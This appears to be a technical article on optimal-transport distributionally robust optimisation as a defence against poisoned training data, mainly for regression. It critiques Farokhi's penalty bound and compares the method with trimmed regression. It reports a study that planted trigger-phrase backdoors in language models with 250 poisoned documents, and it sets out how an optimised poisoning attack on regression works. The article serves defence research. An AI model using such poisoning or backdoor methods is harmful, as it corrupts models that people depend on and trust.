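# Optimal-transport distributionally robust optimisation as a defence against poisoned training data

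## Corrupted training data, transport distances and worst-case training

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of fitting a statistical model to data one does not fully trust. Ordinary fitting minimises the average loss on the training data, whereas DRO minimises the worst-case average loss over a set of probability distributions, usually all those within some distance of the training data. If the distance comes from optimal transport, the mathematical theory of moving mass between arrangements as efficiently as possible, the set includes versions of the data in which some or all of the points have shifted slightly. Researchers have therefore proposed transport-based DRO as a defence against data poisoning, in which an attacker alters or adds training points to change the resulting model.

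Poisoning differs from a test-time attack, also called evasion, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters an input to an already trained model. Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023), in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the standard example, in which adding seemingly negligible noise to a test input makes a neural network predict wrongly. A defender against evasion has clean data to learn from and knows that the disturbance comes later, whereas the victim of poisoning may never see the clean data.

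Language models have made the problem more pressing, since much of their training text comes from the public web, where anyone can write. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase; here, the behaviour was producing gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The backdoors were narrow, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether they survive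 the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

The methods treated here are for regression and related estimation problems, which are far smaller. They are also poorly suited to defending against backdoors, because their guarantees mostly concern average loss on clean data. Clean data hardly ever contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can still have a low average loss on them.

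### Replacing a few points or moving many

Any claim about a defence depends on what the attacker can do. Write $P$ for the clean distribution, from which the data ought to have come, and $\tilde P$ for the corrupted one. The classical model, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace to Peter Huber's papers of the 1960s, is a mixture:

$$\tilde P = (1-\beta)\,P + \beta R .$$

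A share $\beta$ of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution $R$, and the rest comes from the clean distribution $P$. A slightly stronger attacker may choose any $\tilde P$ whose total variation distance from $P$ is at most $\beta$. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so this attacker can suppress chosen parts of $P$ as well as add to it. In the strong contamination model, which Kuhn and colleagues call adaptive, the attacker sees the sample of $n$ points and then replaces up to $\beta n$ of them with anything.

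If the training data is a file of house sales, an attacker under Huber's model can add invented sales. Under total variation, the attacker can also remove cheap sales. Under strong contamination, the attacker can read the actual file, find the few records that most affect the regression line, and overwrite them.

All three models limit how many points the attacker changes, but not how far the replacements may lie from the true values. Small-move corruption can change every record, but the total movement is bounded. A badly calibrated sensor produces such data, and so does an attacker who alters each figure slightly to avoid being noticed. Optimal transport provides the measure of movement needed to state this bound.

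### Transport cost and the Wasserstein distance

Let $\xi$ stand for one data point; in regression, $\xi=(x,y)$ with features $x$ and label $y$. A transport cost $c(\xi,\hat\xi)$ is the price of moving one unit of probability from $\hat\xi$ to $\xi$. A transport plan $\pi$ lists how much probability travels from each place to each other place. Formally it is a joint distribution of a pair $(\xi,\hat\xi)$ in which $\xi$ on its own follows $Q$ and $\hat\xi$ on its own follows $\hat P$. With a norm as the measure of length, and the cost equal to length raised to the power $p$, the Wasserstein distance is

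$$W_p(Q,\hat P)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{\pi}\,\|\xi-\hat\xi\|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

the cost of the cheapest plan, brought back to units of length by the $p$-th root. $W_1$ charges for distance and $W_2$ for squared distance.

Now let $\hat P_n$ be the empirical distribution, which gives each of the $n$ training points weight $1/n$. The ambiguity set is the ball of all distributions $Q$ with $W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho$, where $\rho$ is the radius, and DRO solves

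$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta,\xi)],$$

where $\ell(\theta,\xi)$ is the loss of the model with parameters $\theta$ at the point $\xi$. One can read this as a game in which the modeller chooses $\theta$ and an imagined opponent then rearranges the data within a budget.

The transport cost is an important modelling choice. Shafiee and colleagues point out that a high cost on certain moves makes them unlikely in every distribution in the set, and that an infinite cost forbids them. A modeller who trusts the labels but doubts the features can therefore set the cost of changing a label to infinity. Kuhn and colleagues show that total variation is also a transport distance, with a cost of 1 for every move, however short.

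A small example shows how much the choice of distance matters. Suppose a training set has 100 distinct labels between 0 and 1. One attack raises a single label by 50. Another raises every label by 0.5, and none of the new values equals an original one.

| Change to the 100 labels | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label moved by 50 | 0.5 | about 5 | 0.01 |
| All labels moved by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

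Each label carries a weight of 0.01, so the single large move contributes $0.01\times 50=0.5$ to $W_1$, the same as moving every label by 0.5. $W_2$ squares the distances, which makes the large move count for more than the small ones. It contributes $0.01\times 2500=25$ before the root and 5 after it. (The exact figure lies between 4.9 and 5, because shifting neighbouring labels along can give a slightly smaller total than moving one label the whole way.) Total variation ranks the attacks in the opposite order, because the first changes one per cent of the data and the second moves every label.

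More generally, if an attacker moves a fraction $\beta$ of the data a distance $\Delta$ away from everything else, the poisoned data lie at a distance of about $\beta\Delta$ from the clean data in $W_1$ and about $\sqrt{\beta}\,\Delta$ in $W_2$. When the attacker can choose $\Delta$ freely, as in Huber's model, even 1% of outliers can push the data outside any Wasserstein ball that the modeller fixed in advance. Conversely, a total variation ball of radius below 1 misses the attack that shifts every label slightly. Neither kind of ball contains the other in general, so a defence built on one may not protect against the attacks covered by the other.

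### Moving points compared with reweighting them

Transport is one of two common ways to build an ambiguity set around data. The other keeps the points where they are and changes their weights. If $Q$ gives weight $q_i$ to training point $i$, its $\phi$-divergence from the training data is

$$D_\phi(Q,\hat P_n)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(nq_i),$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$. The choice $\phi(t)=t\log t-t+1$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\phi(t)=(t-1)^2$ the Pearson $\chi^2$-divergence. Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, describe the contrast as one between misspecified likelihoods and misspecified outcomes, and they build a combined distance that permits both changes at once.

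In the example with 100 labels, reweighting copes quite well with the single outlier. Give the bad record weight 0 and each of the others 1/99, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the poisoned data is $\log(100/99)$, or about 0.01. A very small ball therefore contains the sample with the bad record struck out. It does not contain the original sample, and no larger Kullback–Leibler ball does either, since the true value of the altered label is no longer among the observed points and reweighting cannot put it back. When every label has moved by 0.5, reweighting has nothing sound to work with. (A few divergences, total variation and the Hellinger distance among them, have a general form that lets probability appear at new points for a finite price. The Kullback–Leibler and $\chi^2$ balls do not allow it.)

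Worst-case training will not necessarily use a good distribution just because the ambiguity set contains one. DRO minimises the loss under whichever distribution in the set makes it largest, and that distribution tends to give outliers more weight. For the $\chi^2$ ball, Kuhn and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is at most the average loss plus the square root of the radius times the standard deviation of the loss. The standard-deviation term penalises models whose loss varies widely between training points. With transport balls, the penalty depends on how steeply the loss changes when a point moves.

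### From a worst case to a penalty

Taken literally, the inner problem of DRO is a search over infinitely many distributions, and Shafiee and colleagues note that merely checking whether a given distribution lies in the ball is already intractable in general (#P-hard). What makes the method practical is a duality theorem, which replaces the search by a problem in a single number $\lambda$. Under mild continuity conditions on the loss and the cost,

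$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta,\xi)]
=\inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{\xi}\big[\ell(\theta,\xi)-\lambda\|\xi-\hat\xi_i\|^p\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ acts as a price for transport. At a given price each training point $\hat\xi_i$ moves on its own, to wherever the gain in loss exceeds the cost of the journey by the most. If the price is low, the points travel far and the sum is large. If it is high, they stay near home, but the term $\lambda\rho^p$ grows. The best $\lambda$ balances the two. (Shafiee and colleagues put the budget on the cost itself, before the root, so their radius corresponds to $\rho^p$ here.)

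For linear regression we can do the calculation by hand, and two results will come up repeatedly. Both use the dual norm, $\|v\|_*=\sup\{\langle v,\xi\rangle:\|\xi\|\le 1\}$, which is the most that the linear function $\langle v,\xi\rangle$ can increase per unit of movement in $\xi$. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. If we measure movement by the largest change in any coordinate, the dual norm is the sum of absolute values, which the lasso uses as its penalty.

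Start with the absolute loss $|y-\theta^\top x|$ and $W_1$. The prediction error is, up to its sign, the linear function $\langle(\theta,-1),(x,y)\rangle$, so the loss can rise by at most $L=\|(\theta,-1)\|_*$ per unit of movement. Suppose the price $\lambda$ is below $L$. Then a point that moves in the steepest direction gains more than it pays for every unit of distance, and the inner supremum is infinite. Suppose instead that $\lambda$ is at least $L$. Then no move pays, every point stays put, and the sum is just the average loss. The cheapest admissible price is $\lambda=L$, which gives

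$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q\,|y-\theta^\top x|=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|y_i-\theta^\top x_i|+\rho\,\|(\theta,-1)\|_* .$$

If labels cannot move, the same argument leaves $\rho\|\theta\|_*$, the radius times the dual norm of the coefficients alone. Kuhn and colleagues prove more generally that, for any convex loss with a bounded slope, the worst case over a $W_1$ ball equals the average loss plus the radius times the steepest slope, provided that the points can move anywhere in space. If the data have a known range, such as exam marks between 0 and 100, this sum is still an upper bound but may overstate the worst case. Their proof also constructs a sequence of distributions that approaches the worst case, in which a smaller and smaller share $q$ of the probability moves a distance $\rho/q$ that grows without limit. This corresponds to an attacker who plants a very few, very distant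 outliers.

For the squared loss and $W_2$, write $r_i=y_i-\theta^\top x_i$ for the residuals, $M$ for the average of $r_i^2$, and $A=\|(\theta,-1)\|_*$. A result of Shafiee and colleagues on linear models reduces the movement of each point to one number $\gamma$, the distance travelled in the most harmful direction:

$$\sup_\gamma\big[(r_i+\gamma A)^2-\lambda\gamma^2\big]=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-A^2}\,r_i^2\qquad\text{for }\lambda>A^2 .$$

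Averaging over the points and adding the budget term leaves $\lambda\rho^2+\lambda M/(\lambda-A^2)$ to minimise. Calculus gives $\lambda=A^2+A\sqrt M/\rho$, and at that price the expression is the perfect square $(\sqrt M+\rho A)^2$. Taking roots,

$$\sqrt{\sup_{Q:\,W_2(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q\,(y-\theta^\top x)^2}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\theta^\top x_i)^2}+\rho\,\|(\theta,-1)\|_* .$$

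As before, $\|\theta\|_*$ replaces $\|(\theta,-1)\|_*$ when only features can move. Substituting the best $\lambda$ back into the formula for $\gamma$ shows that the worst case multiplies every residual by the same factor, $1+\rho A/\sqrt M$. So the points that the model fits worst move furthest, and points on the regression line don't move. This opponent spreads its changes over the data, unlike the one in the $W_1$ ball.

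For a regression on one feature with slope 2, Euclidean length and $\rho=0.1$, the penalty is $0.1\times\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.22. A root-mean-square error of 1 on the training data therefore becomes about 1.22 in the worst case. A flatter line would have a smaller penalty. In both formulas the penalty depends only on the coefficients and the radius, so it is the same whichever records an attacker has altered and does not help identify them.

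### Before and after the decision

A defence against poisoning has to deal with several gaps between the data and the world, and they open in a definite order. A clean distribution $P$ exists. Contamination turns it into $\tilde P$. Sampling turns $\tilde P$ into a finite training set with empirical distribution $\hat P_n$, which differs from $\tilde P$ by chance. The modeller fits $\theta$. Then somebody uses the model, perhaps in a place or at a time where the data follow yet another distribution $P'$. (In the strong contamination model the attacker acts after the sampling, but still before the fitting.)

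*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two fields by whether problems occur before or after a decision is made. It assigns overfitting and later distribution shift, which cause trouble after the decision, to DRO. Contamination happens before the decision and belongs to robust statistics, the older study of estimation with outliers. On this account, robust statistics can assume a favourable correction of the data, whereas DRO assumes an unfavourable change.

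Defending against test-time attacks is naturally a DRO problem. Kuhn and colleagues show that if the ambiguity set lets every point move by at most $\rho$ (a ball in the distance $W_\infty$), the worst-case loss is the average over the training points of the highest loss within distance $\rho$ of each. Adversarial training, the usual defence of neural networks against altered inputs, minimises this same loss.

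Using DRO against poisoned training data therefore takes the method out of its home territory. It can still give a guarantee, because the definition of a worst case does not depend on the order of events. If the clean distribution lies in the ball around the poisoned sample, then for every $\theta$

$$\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta,\xi)]\ \le\ \sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta,\xi)],$$

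and the modeller knows a ceiling for the loss on clean data without having seen any. If the clean distribution lies outside, the inequality may fail and the guarantee is gone. By the triangle inequality, the clean distribution is certain to lie inside when

$$\rho\ \ge\ W_p(\hat P_n,\tilde P)+W_p(\tilde P,P),$$

that is, when the radius covers the sampling error and the contamination together. Protection against a later shift as well requires a further term $W_p(P,P')$. More data shrink the sampling error. They do nothing about the contamination, so a radius that falls to zero as the sample grows, a common choice when the only worry is overfitting, will sooner or later be too small for a poisoned source.

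Leaving sampling error aside, suppose the ball only has to contain the original 100 labels. A $W_2$ radius of 0.5 is enough against the attack that moves every label by 0.5, but the attack on a single label requires a radius of about 5, which makes the penalty $\rho\|(\theta,-1)\|_*$ ten times as large. That ball also contains every dataset in which all the labels are wrong by 4 or by 5, so the modeller has to accept a penalty that guards against those too. With $W_1$, a radius of 0.5 is enough for both attacks, which is one argument for using $W_1$ when outliers are the concern.

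A further limit is that the guarantee bounds the clean loss without ensuring a better estimate. Suppose the modeller estimates the average label with a single number $m$ under the squared loss $(y-m)^2$. There are no features, so the penalty is $\rho\times 1$ for every $m$. The worst-case objective is then the root-mean-square error plus a constant, and its minimiser is the average of the poisoned labels. Both attacks raise that average by exactly 0.5, and DRO returns it unchanged at every radius. The ceiling on the clean loss is valid if the radius is sufficient, but the estimate is as wrong as it would have been without DRO. DRO can improve the estimate only when the penalty varies with $\theta$, because it then favours coefficients that make the loss less sensitive to movement of the data. Whether those coefficients are closer to the right ones depends on the problem and the attack.

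### Moment conditions and instruments

Some estimation problems do not begin with a loss. They begin with an equation that the true parameters satisfy on average, called a moment condition:

$$\mathbb E_P[\psi(\xi;\theta)]=0\quad\text{at the true }\theta .$$

The mean is the simplest case, with $\psi=y-m$. Least squares with one feature and no intercept is another, with the condition $\mathbb E[(y-\theta x)\,x]=0$, which requires the prediction errors to be uncorrelated with the feature.

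That requirement fails when a hidden factor influences both sides of the regression. Suppose we want to know whether going to the gym lowers people's resting heart rate. People who go often also tend to eat and sleep well, which lowers heart rate too. A regression of heart rate on gym visits therefore includes the effect of these habits in its estimate of the gym's effect. Here the visits are the treatment $T$, heart rate is the outcome $Y$, and the healthy habits, which nobody recorded, are a hidden confounder.

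Now suppose that the town raffled off free gym passes. Winning the raffle ($Z=1$) makes people go more often. It has no effect on the heart rate except through the visits, and since the draw was random it has nothing to do with anyone's habits. A variable with these three properties is an instrument. Instrumental variable regression replaces the faulty condition of least squares by one that uses the instrument,

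$$\mathbb E\big[(Y-a-\theta T)\,h(Z)\big]=0,$$

where the instrument function $h$ decides how much weight each person's prediction error receives. The errors may be related to the visits; they only have to average out with respect to the raffle. With $h(Z)=1$ and $h(Z)=Z$ there are two equations for the two unknowns, and together they require the errors to average zero among winners and among losers separately. If winners go three times a week and have an average heart rate of 66, while losers go once a week and have an average of 70, then $66=a+3\theta$ and $70=a+\theta$. The solution is $\theta=-2$, so each weekly visit lowers the heart rate by two beats a minute.

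A raffle gives only two groups to compare, and so only two independent conditions, which are enough for a straight line. If the effect of the treatment may be any curve $g(T)$, the instrument needs many values, and $\mathbb E[Y-g(T)\mid Z]=0$ must hold at each of them. Under standard technical conditions, this is equivalent to requiring $\mathbb E[(Y-g(T))\,h(Z)]=0$ for every function $h$ of the instrument, which turns the single equation into an infinite family.

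Estimates of this kind can be very sensitive to corrupted data, because they divide one difference by another. Suppose there are 100 winners and an attacker raises their average recorded heart rate by 0.5, either by adding 50 to one record or 0.5 to all. The estimated effect then changes by $0.5/2=0.25$. If the passes had been less attractive, and winners had gone only 0.2 times a week more than losers, the same tampering would have changed the estimate by 2.5, more than the whole effect. Econometricians call an instrument weak if it hardly affects the treatment. Weak instruments give unreliable estimates even on clean data, and tampering makes the estimates less reliable still.

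DRO does not apply directly to a moment condition, since there is no loss to maximise. For linear instrumental variable regression, the estimator can be rewritten as a least-squares problem, with a Wasserstein ball placed around the data of that problem. Another approach is to choose the $\theta$ for which the data would have to change least for the moment conditions to hold exactly. If the change consists of new weights on the observed points, this leads to empirical likelihood, a long-established method. If the points themselves may move, the change is measured by a transport distance or a smoothed version of one, such as the Sinkhorn distance, which adds an entropy term to the transport cost. The transport version requires deciding how much each kind of move counts. In the gym example, this includes deciding how large a change in heart rate counts for as much as a change of one visit a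 week.

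## A Wasserstein ball as a norm penalty on poisoned regression data

*Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* (Farokhi, 2020) was an early proposal to use Wasserstein DRO specifically against poisoning. Earlier work had found that regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, makes one kind of linear classifier less sensitive to bad training data, but nobody had explained in general why. Farokhi's explanation is that the penalty stands in for the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball, and that a large enough ball contains the clean distribution.

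### How large the ball has to be

The attack follows Huber's mixture model, $\tilde P=(1-\beta)P+\beta R$, and the training records are independent draws from $\tilde P$. Farokhi also assumes that $\tilde P$ has light tails, meaning that $\mathbb E\exp(\|\xi\|^a)$ is finite for some $a>1$. Bounded data satisfy this assumption. It restricts the poison as well as the clean data, since both are part of the mixture.

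The central lemma states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$W_1(\hat P_n,P)\ \le\ \zeta_n(\delta)+\beta\,W_1(R,P).$$

These two terms are the sampling error and the contamination from the triangle inequality in the previous section. Farokhi bounds the first with a known result on the distance between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from. The second is the transport cost of moving only the poison and leaving the clean share of $\tilde P$ where it is.

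The contamination term is exact, so a better proof could not reduce it. The distance $W_1$ between two distributions equals the largest difference in average value that any function with slope at most 1 can have under them. For every such function, the difference in average value between $\tilde P$ and $P$ is exactly $\beta$ times the difference between $R$ and $P$, so $W_1(\tilde P,P)=\beta W_1(R,P)$.

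The sampling term shrinks slowly. For large samples it is

$$\zeta_n(\delta)=\Big(\frac{\log(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/d},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and labels together (when that exceeds 2) and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants to which the lemma gives no values. One of Farokhi's datasets has 11 features and one label, so $d=12$, and halving the sampling term would take $2^{12}=4096$ times as many records.

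If $\rho$ is at least the sum of the two terms, the upper bound on the clean loss holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The theorem as printed uses $\beta$ for both the share of poison and the failure probability. Read literally, the guarantee for a dataset with 20% poison would hold with probability 80%. The proof doesn't require the two numbers to be equal, and the lemma treats them separately.

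This model excludes an attacker who reads the clean records before choosing points to suit them, because the added points are then no longer drawn independently from a fixed $R$. The argument still works with a small change. The distance from the poisoned sample to $P$ is at most $(1-\beta)$ times the distance from the clean records to $P$, plus $\beta$ times the distance from the added points to $P$.

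### From the ball to a penalty, and a missing term

Farokhi does not solve the worst-case problem exactly. The method minimises the upper bound from the previous section, the average loss plus the radius times the steepest slope $L(\theta)$ of the loss,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta,\xi_i)+\rho L(\theta),$$

so the guarantee carries over.

For the squared loss, $L(\theta)$ is finite only if the data are bounded, because the slope of a square grows with the residual. If the data are unbounded, moving a share $q$ of them a distance $\rho/q$, as with the distant outliers of the previous section, adds about $q(\rho/q)^2=\rho^2/q$ to the loss, up to a factor that depends on the model. This increase grows without limit as $q$ shrinks. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) gives a similar construction for general $W_p$.

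Farokhi accordingly assumes that features have length at most $X$ and labels have size at most $Y$. Write $\theta$ for the slopes, $b$ for the intercept and $\bar\theta=(\theta,b)$ for both. With the loss $\tfrac12(\theta^\top x+b-y)^2$, the penalty in the paper is

$$\rho\,\big[(X+1)\|\bar\theta\|_*^2+Y\|\bar\theta\|_*\big].$$

The penalty can be very large because it depends on the loss's steepest slope in the permitted range. For one feature with $X=3$, labels with $Y=10$, a regression slope of 2 and no intercept, the bracket equals $4\times4+10\times2=36$. A radius of 0.1 then adds 3.6 to the objective, whereas a model with a root-mean-square error of 1 has an average loss of 0.5.

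The derivation also omits the derivative of the loss with respect to the label. If $r$ is the residual, the gradient with respect to the whole data point is $r\,(\theta,-1)$, whose dual norm is $|r|\,\|(\theta,-1)\|_*$. Farokhi has $|r|\,\|\theta\|_*$, without the $-1$. The same omission occurs for the absolute loss, for which the paper gives $L(\theta)=\|\bar\theta\|_*$. (The training objective for that loss then squares the norm, which looks like a misprint.) For logistic regression, Farokhi does include the label derivative and obtains $L(\theta)=(X+Y+2)\|\bar\theta\|_*$.

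The omission can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose that every clean label is 1, and that 10% of the training data are poison with the same features but the label 0. Ignoring sampling error, the required radius is 0.1. A model that always predicts 0 has an average absolute loss of 0.9 on the poisoned data and 1 on the clean data. All its coefficients are zero, so the printed penalty is zero and the claimed ceiling is 0.9, which is below the clean loss. With the label term, the penalty is 0.1 and the ceiling is exactly 1.

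It is better to restore the missing term than to treat the printed formula as correct for a ball in which labels cannot move. In such a ball, a clean distribution whose overall distribution of labels differs from the poisoned one lies at infinite distance, so no radius protects against an attack on labels. With Euclidean length, $\|(\theta,-1)\|_*$ is at most $\|\theta\|_*+1$, so the corrected penalty still consists of a squared norm, a norm and a constant, with different weights. Farokhi's experiments use hand-chosen weights, so the omission affects the theorem but not the plotted results.

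### Experiments with random poison

Farokhi split each of three datasets equally into training and test sets, and poisoned a growing share $\beta$ of the data.

| Data | Records | Model | Change to the poisoned records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine quality scores | 1,599 | linear | features become Gaussian noise with variance 4, or the label becomes 10, the top score |
| Boston house prices | 506 | linear | features become Gaussian noise with variance 100 |
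| Adult (1994 census incomes) | 48,842 | logistic | the income label is negated |

Farokhi plots test performance against $\beta$ for several hand-picked penalties. On the wine data, the penalised models did clearly better than ordinary regression under heavy poisoning but worse without poison. Farokhi attributes the worse results on clean data to the conservatism of worst-case training. The penalties also helped on the Boston and Adult data. The paper does not calculate the radius that the lemma requires for any of these attacks, or compare the clean loss with its ceiling. The experiments therefore test whether shrinking coefficients helps, which concerns ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared norm) as much as DRO.

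Shrinkage does not obviously help against these attacks. Suppose a single feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and an attack replaces it in 20% of the records with noise of variance 4. The noise is unrelated to the labels, so the least-squares slope falls to $0.8/(0.8+0.8)$, half its true value. A penalty would shrink the slope further and increase the clean loss. The improvement in the published curves must therefore come from something this example lacks, perhaps features whose means are far from zero.

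The penalty has a different advantage against the attack that sets wine scores to 10. That attack raises the predictions, while Farokhi's penalty pulls them down towards zero because it covers the intercept. If the attack had set the scores to 0, both would have lowered the predictions.

The Adult data are also a weak test because good results on them may be due more to the data than to the penalty. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran the best known poisoning attacks on undefended linear classifiers. With a poisoning budget of 3%, the attacks raised the error by more than 30 percentage points on the Enron spam data but were ineffective on Adult.

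### When only the labels can move

Many poisoning attacks on regression change only the labels, such as the prices in a file of house sales. The natural ambiguity set for this threat, which assigns infinite transport cost to feature changes but allows labels to change, has no effect on the fitted model.

For the absolute loss and $W_1$, moving a label by $v$ raises $|y-f(x)|$ by at most $|v|$, and raises it by exactly that much if the label moves away from the prediction. The opponent therefore gains $\rho$ whatever the model is:

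$$\sup_{Q}\ \mathbb E_Q|y-f(x)|=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|y_i-f(x_i)|+\rho .$$

For the squared loss and $W_2$, let label $i$ move by $v_i$, subject to $\frac1n\sum v_i^2\le\rho^2$. The root-mean-square of $r_i+v_i$ is at most the root-mean-square of the residuals $r_i$ plus that of the movements $v_i$, with equality when every movement is the same non-negative multiple of its residual. So

$$\sqrt{\sup_{Q}\ \mathbb E_Q(y-f(x))^2}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-f(x_i))^2}+\rho .$$

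In both cases the worst-case objective is the ordinary objective plus a constant, so the minimiser is the ordinary regression on the poisoned data at every radius. The argument does not require $f$ to be linear. The mean with a poisoned label in the previous section was the simplest example.

The result requires that labels can move without limit. If they have a known range, as wine scores do, the opponent may be unable to move them as far as the ball allows, and the extra term can then vary with the model. The result also requires a loss that depends on the label only through the prediction error. In logistic regression, flipping a label changes the loss by the size of the score $\theta^\top x+b$, so a label-only ball does penalise confident predictions.

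### The cost of letting features move

The ball changes the fit only if the modeller lets features move, even if the attacker changed only labels. Suppose the true relation is $y=2x+e$, with $x$ and the noise $e$ standard normal, and an attacker raises a random 5% of the labels by 20. The contamination term is then $0.05\times20=1$, so the modeller needs a radius of about 1.

If only features can move, the penalty under the absolute loss is $\rho|\theta|$. Changing the slope from zero to $\theta$ changes the prediction at $x$ by $\theta x$, so it can reduce the average loss by at most $|\theta|\,\mathbb E|x|$. For a standard normal feature, $\mathbb E|x|=\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. Once $\rho$ exceeds this, any nonzero slope adds more penalty than it removes in loss, so the fitted slope is zero however strong the true relation. The threshold is the same for several independent standard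 normal features if their movement is measured by Euclidean length.

The outcome for other balls depends on the transport cost of moving a label relative to a feature. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* uses the cost $\|x-x'\|+\kappa|y-y'|$, where $\kappa$ weights label changes. The penalty for the absolute loss is then $\rho\max(\|\theta\|_*,1/\kappa)$, which is constant until the slope reaches $1/\kappa$. The table gives the fitted slope and clean absolute loss in the example for $\rho=1$ and a very large sample.

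| What the ball allows to move | Fitted slope | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary absolute-loss regression) | 2 | 0.80 |
| Labels only | 2 | 0.80 |
| Both, with $\kappa=1$ | 1 | 1.13 |
| Both, with Euclidean length | 0.74 | 1.29 |
| Features only | 0 | 1.79 |

Undefended regression does best here. The absolute loss is already robust to a few false labels, and these do not tilt the fitted line because the attacker picked the records at random. The balls in the second, third and fourth rows contain the clean distribution, so their guarantees are valid, though they can be loose. The label-only ball, for example, guarantees a clean loss of at most about 2.8, while the true clean loss is 0.80. The features-only ball has no guarantee because the clean labels lie outside it.

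The fitted slope depends strongly on $\kappa$. Raising 5% of the labels by 20 has a transport cost of $\kappa$, so the modeller would set $\rho=\kappa$. In this example the slope is then the smaller of 2 and $1/\kappa$. With $\kappa=0.5$ the result is the same as ordinary regression, and with $\kappa=2$ the slope falls to 0.5. The modeller cannot determine the right value of $\kappa$ from the data.

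All of this assumes that the modeller knows the attacker moved the labels by 20. In practice the attacker chooses $R$, which determines the distance $W_1(R,P)$ in the lemma's radius.

### Poison optimised against the regression

Real attackers need not pick records at random. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, made the first systematic study of poisoning attacks on linear regression. Their attacker solves a problem with two levels,

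$$\max_{D_p}\ \text{error}\big(\hat\theta(D_p)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta(D_p)\ \text{minimises the training loss on}\ D_{\text{clean}}\cup D_p ,$$

choosing the poison points $D_p$ so that the model trained on them does as badly as possible. The attack copies some clean records and switches their labels towards the opposite end of the range. It then calculates how the refitted model's error would change if a poison point moved slightly, moves the point in the most damaging direction, refits, and repeats. Earlier attacks of this type, on classifiers, kept the labels fixed during the search, while this one can adjust labels and features together.

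Jagielski and colleagues poisoned regression data on loans, house prices and doses of the anticoagulant warfarin, at rates of 4% to 20%, with features and labels scaled to between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the mean squared error rose to 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model. With 20% poison, the lasso's recommended warfarin dose changed by about 139% or more for half of the patients.

The attacked models included ridge regression and the lasso, which use norm penalties of the kind that Farokhi derives. On the house data, the ridge model's error rose by a factor of 60, so a norm penalty does not by itself protect against a determined attacker. But these penalties were meant to prevent overfitting, and their weights were not chosen to cover the distance between the clean and poisoned data.

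Heavier penalties might have limited the damage. One attack on the lasso gave a mean squared error of 0.369 on the house data at 12% poison. A sufficiently large penalty on the slopes produces a model that ignores every feature and predicts the average of the poisoned labels. Its error would be at most about $0.25+0.12^2$, or 0.26, because the variance of a label between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25 and 12% poison can shift the average by at most 0.12.

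It is hard to choose a weight that protects against poison and still allows useful prediction. The scaled house data have 275 features and a label, so two records can be up to $\sqrt{276}\approx16.6$ apart. Ignoring sampling error, a radius certain to cover every attack with 4% poison is $0.04\times16.6=0.66$. Since $\|(\theta,-1)\|_*$ is at least 1 for Euclidean length, the upper bound on the clean absolute loss is at least 0.66 for every model. Always predicting 0.5 has a loss of at most 0.5 without using any data, so this guarantee is useless.

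In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) studied penalties on classifiers under optimised attacks. A penalty weight fixed in advance was either too heavy for clean data or too light for poisoned data. Tuning the weight on a small trusted dataset gave both accuracy and robustness, and the chosen weight increased with the amount of poison, as the radius in Farokhi's lemma does. The experiments used logistic regression and neural networks for classification, so they support the method in linear regression only indirectly. They also show that earlier work was pessimistic about penalties partly because it held the weight constant while the attack grew.

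### Trimmed regression as a rival

Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence called TRIM, which works in the opposite way to DRO. It looks for the model and the subset of records that fit each other best:

$$\min_{\theta,\,I}\ \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}(y_i-\theta^\top x_i-b)^2\quad\text{with } |I| \text{ equal to the number of clean records.}$$

The algorithm fits a model to a random subset, keeps the records with the smallest residuals, refits on those, and repeats until the loss stops falling. Selecting records this way is the favourable correction of the data that Blanchet and colleagues associate with robust statistics. The penalised versions of the algorithm add the usual penalty.

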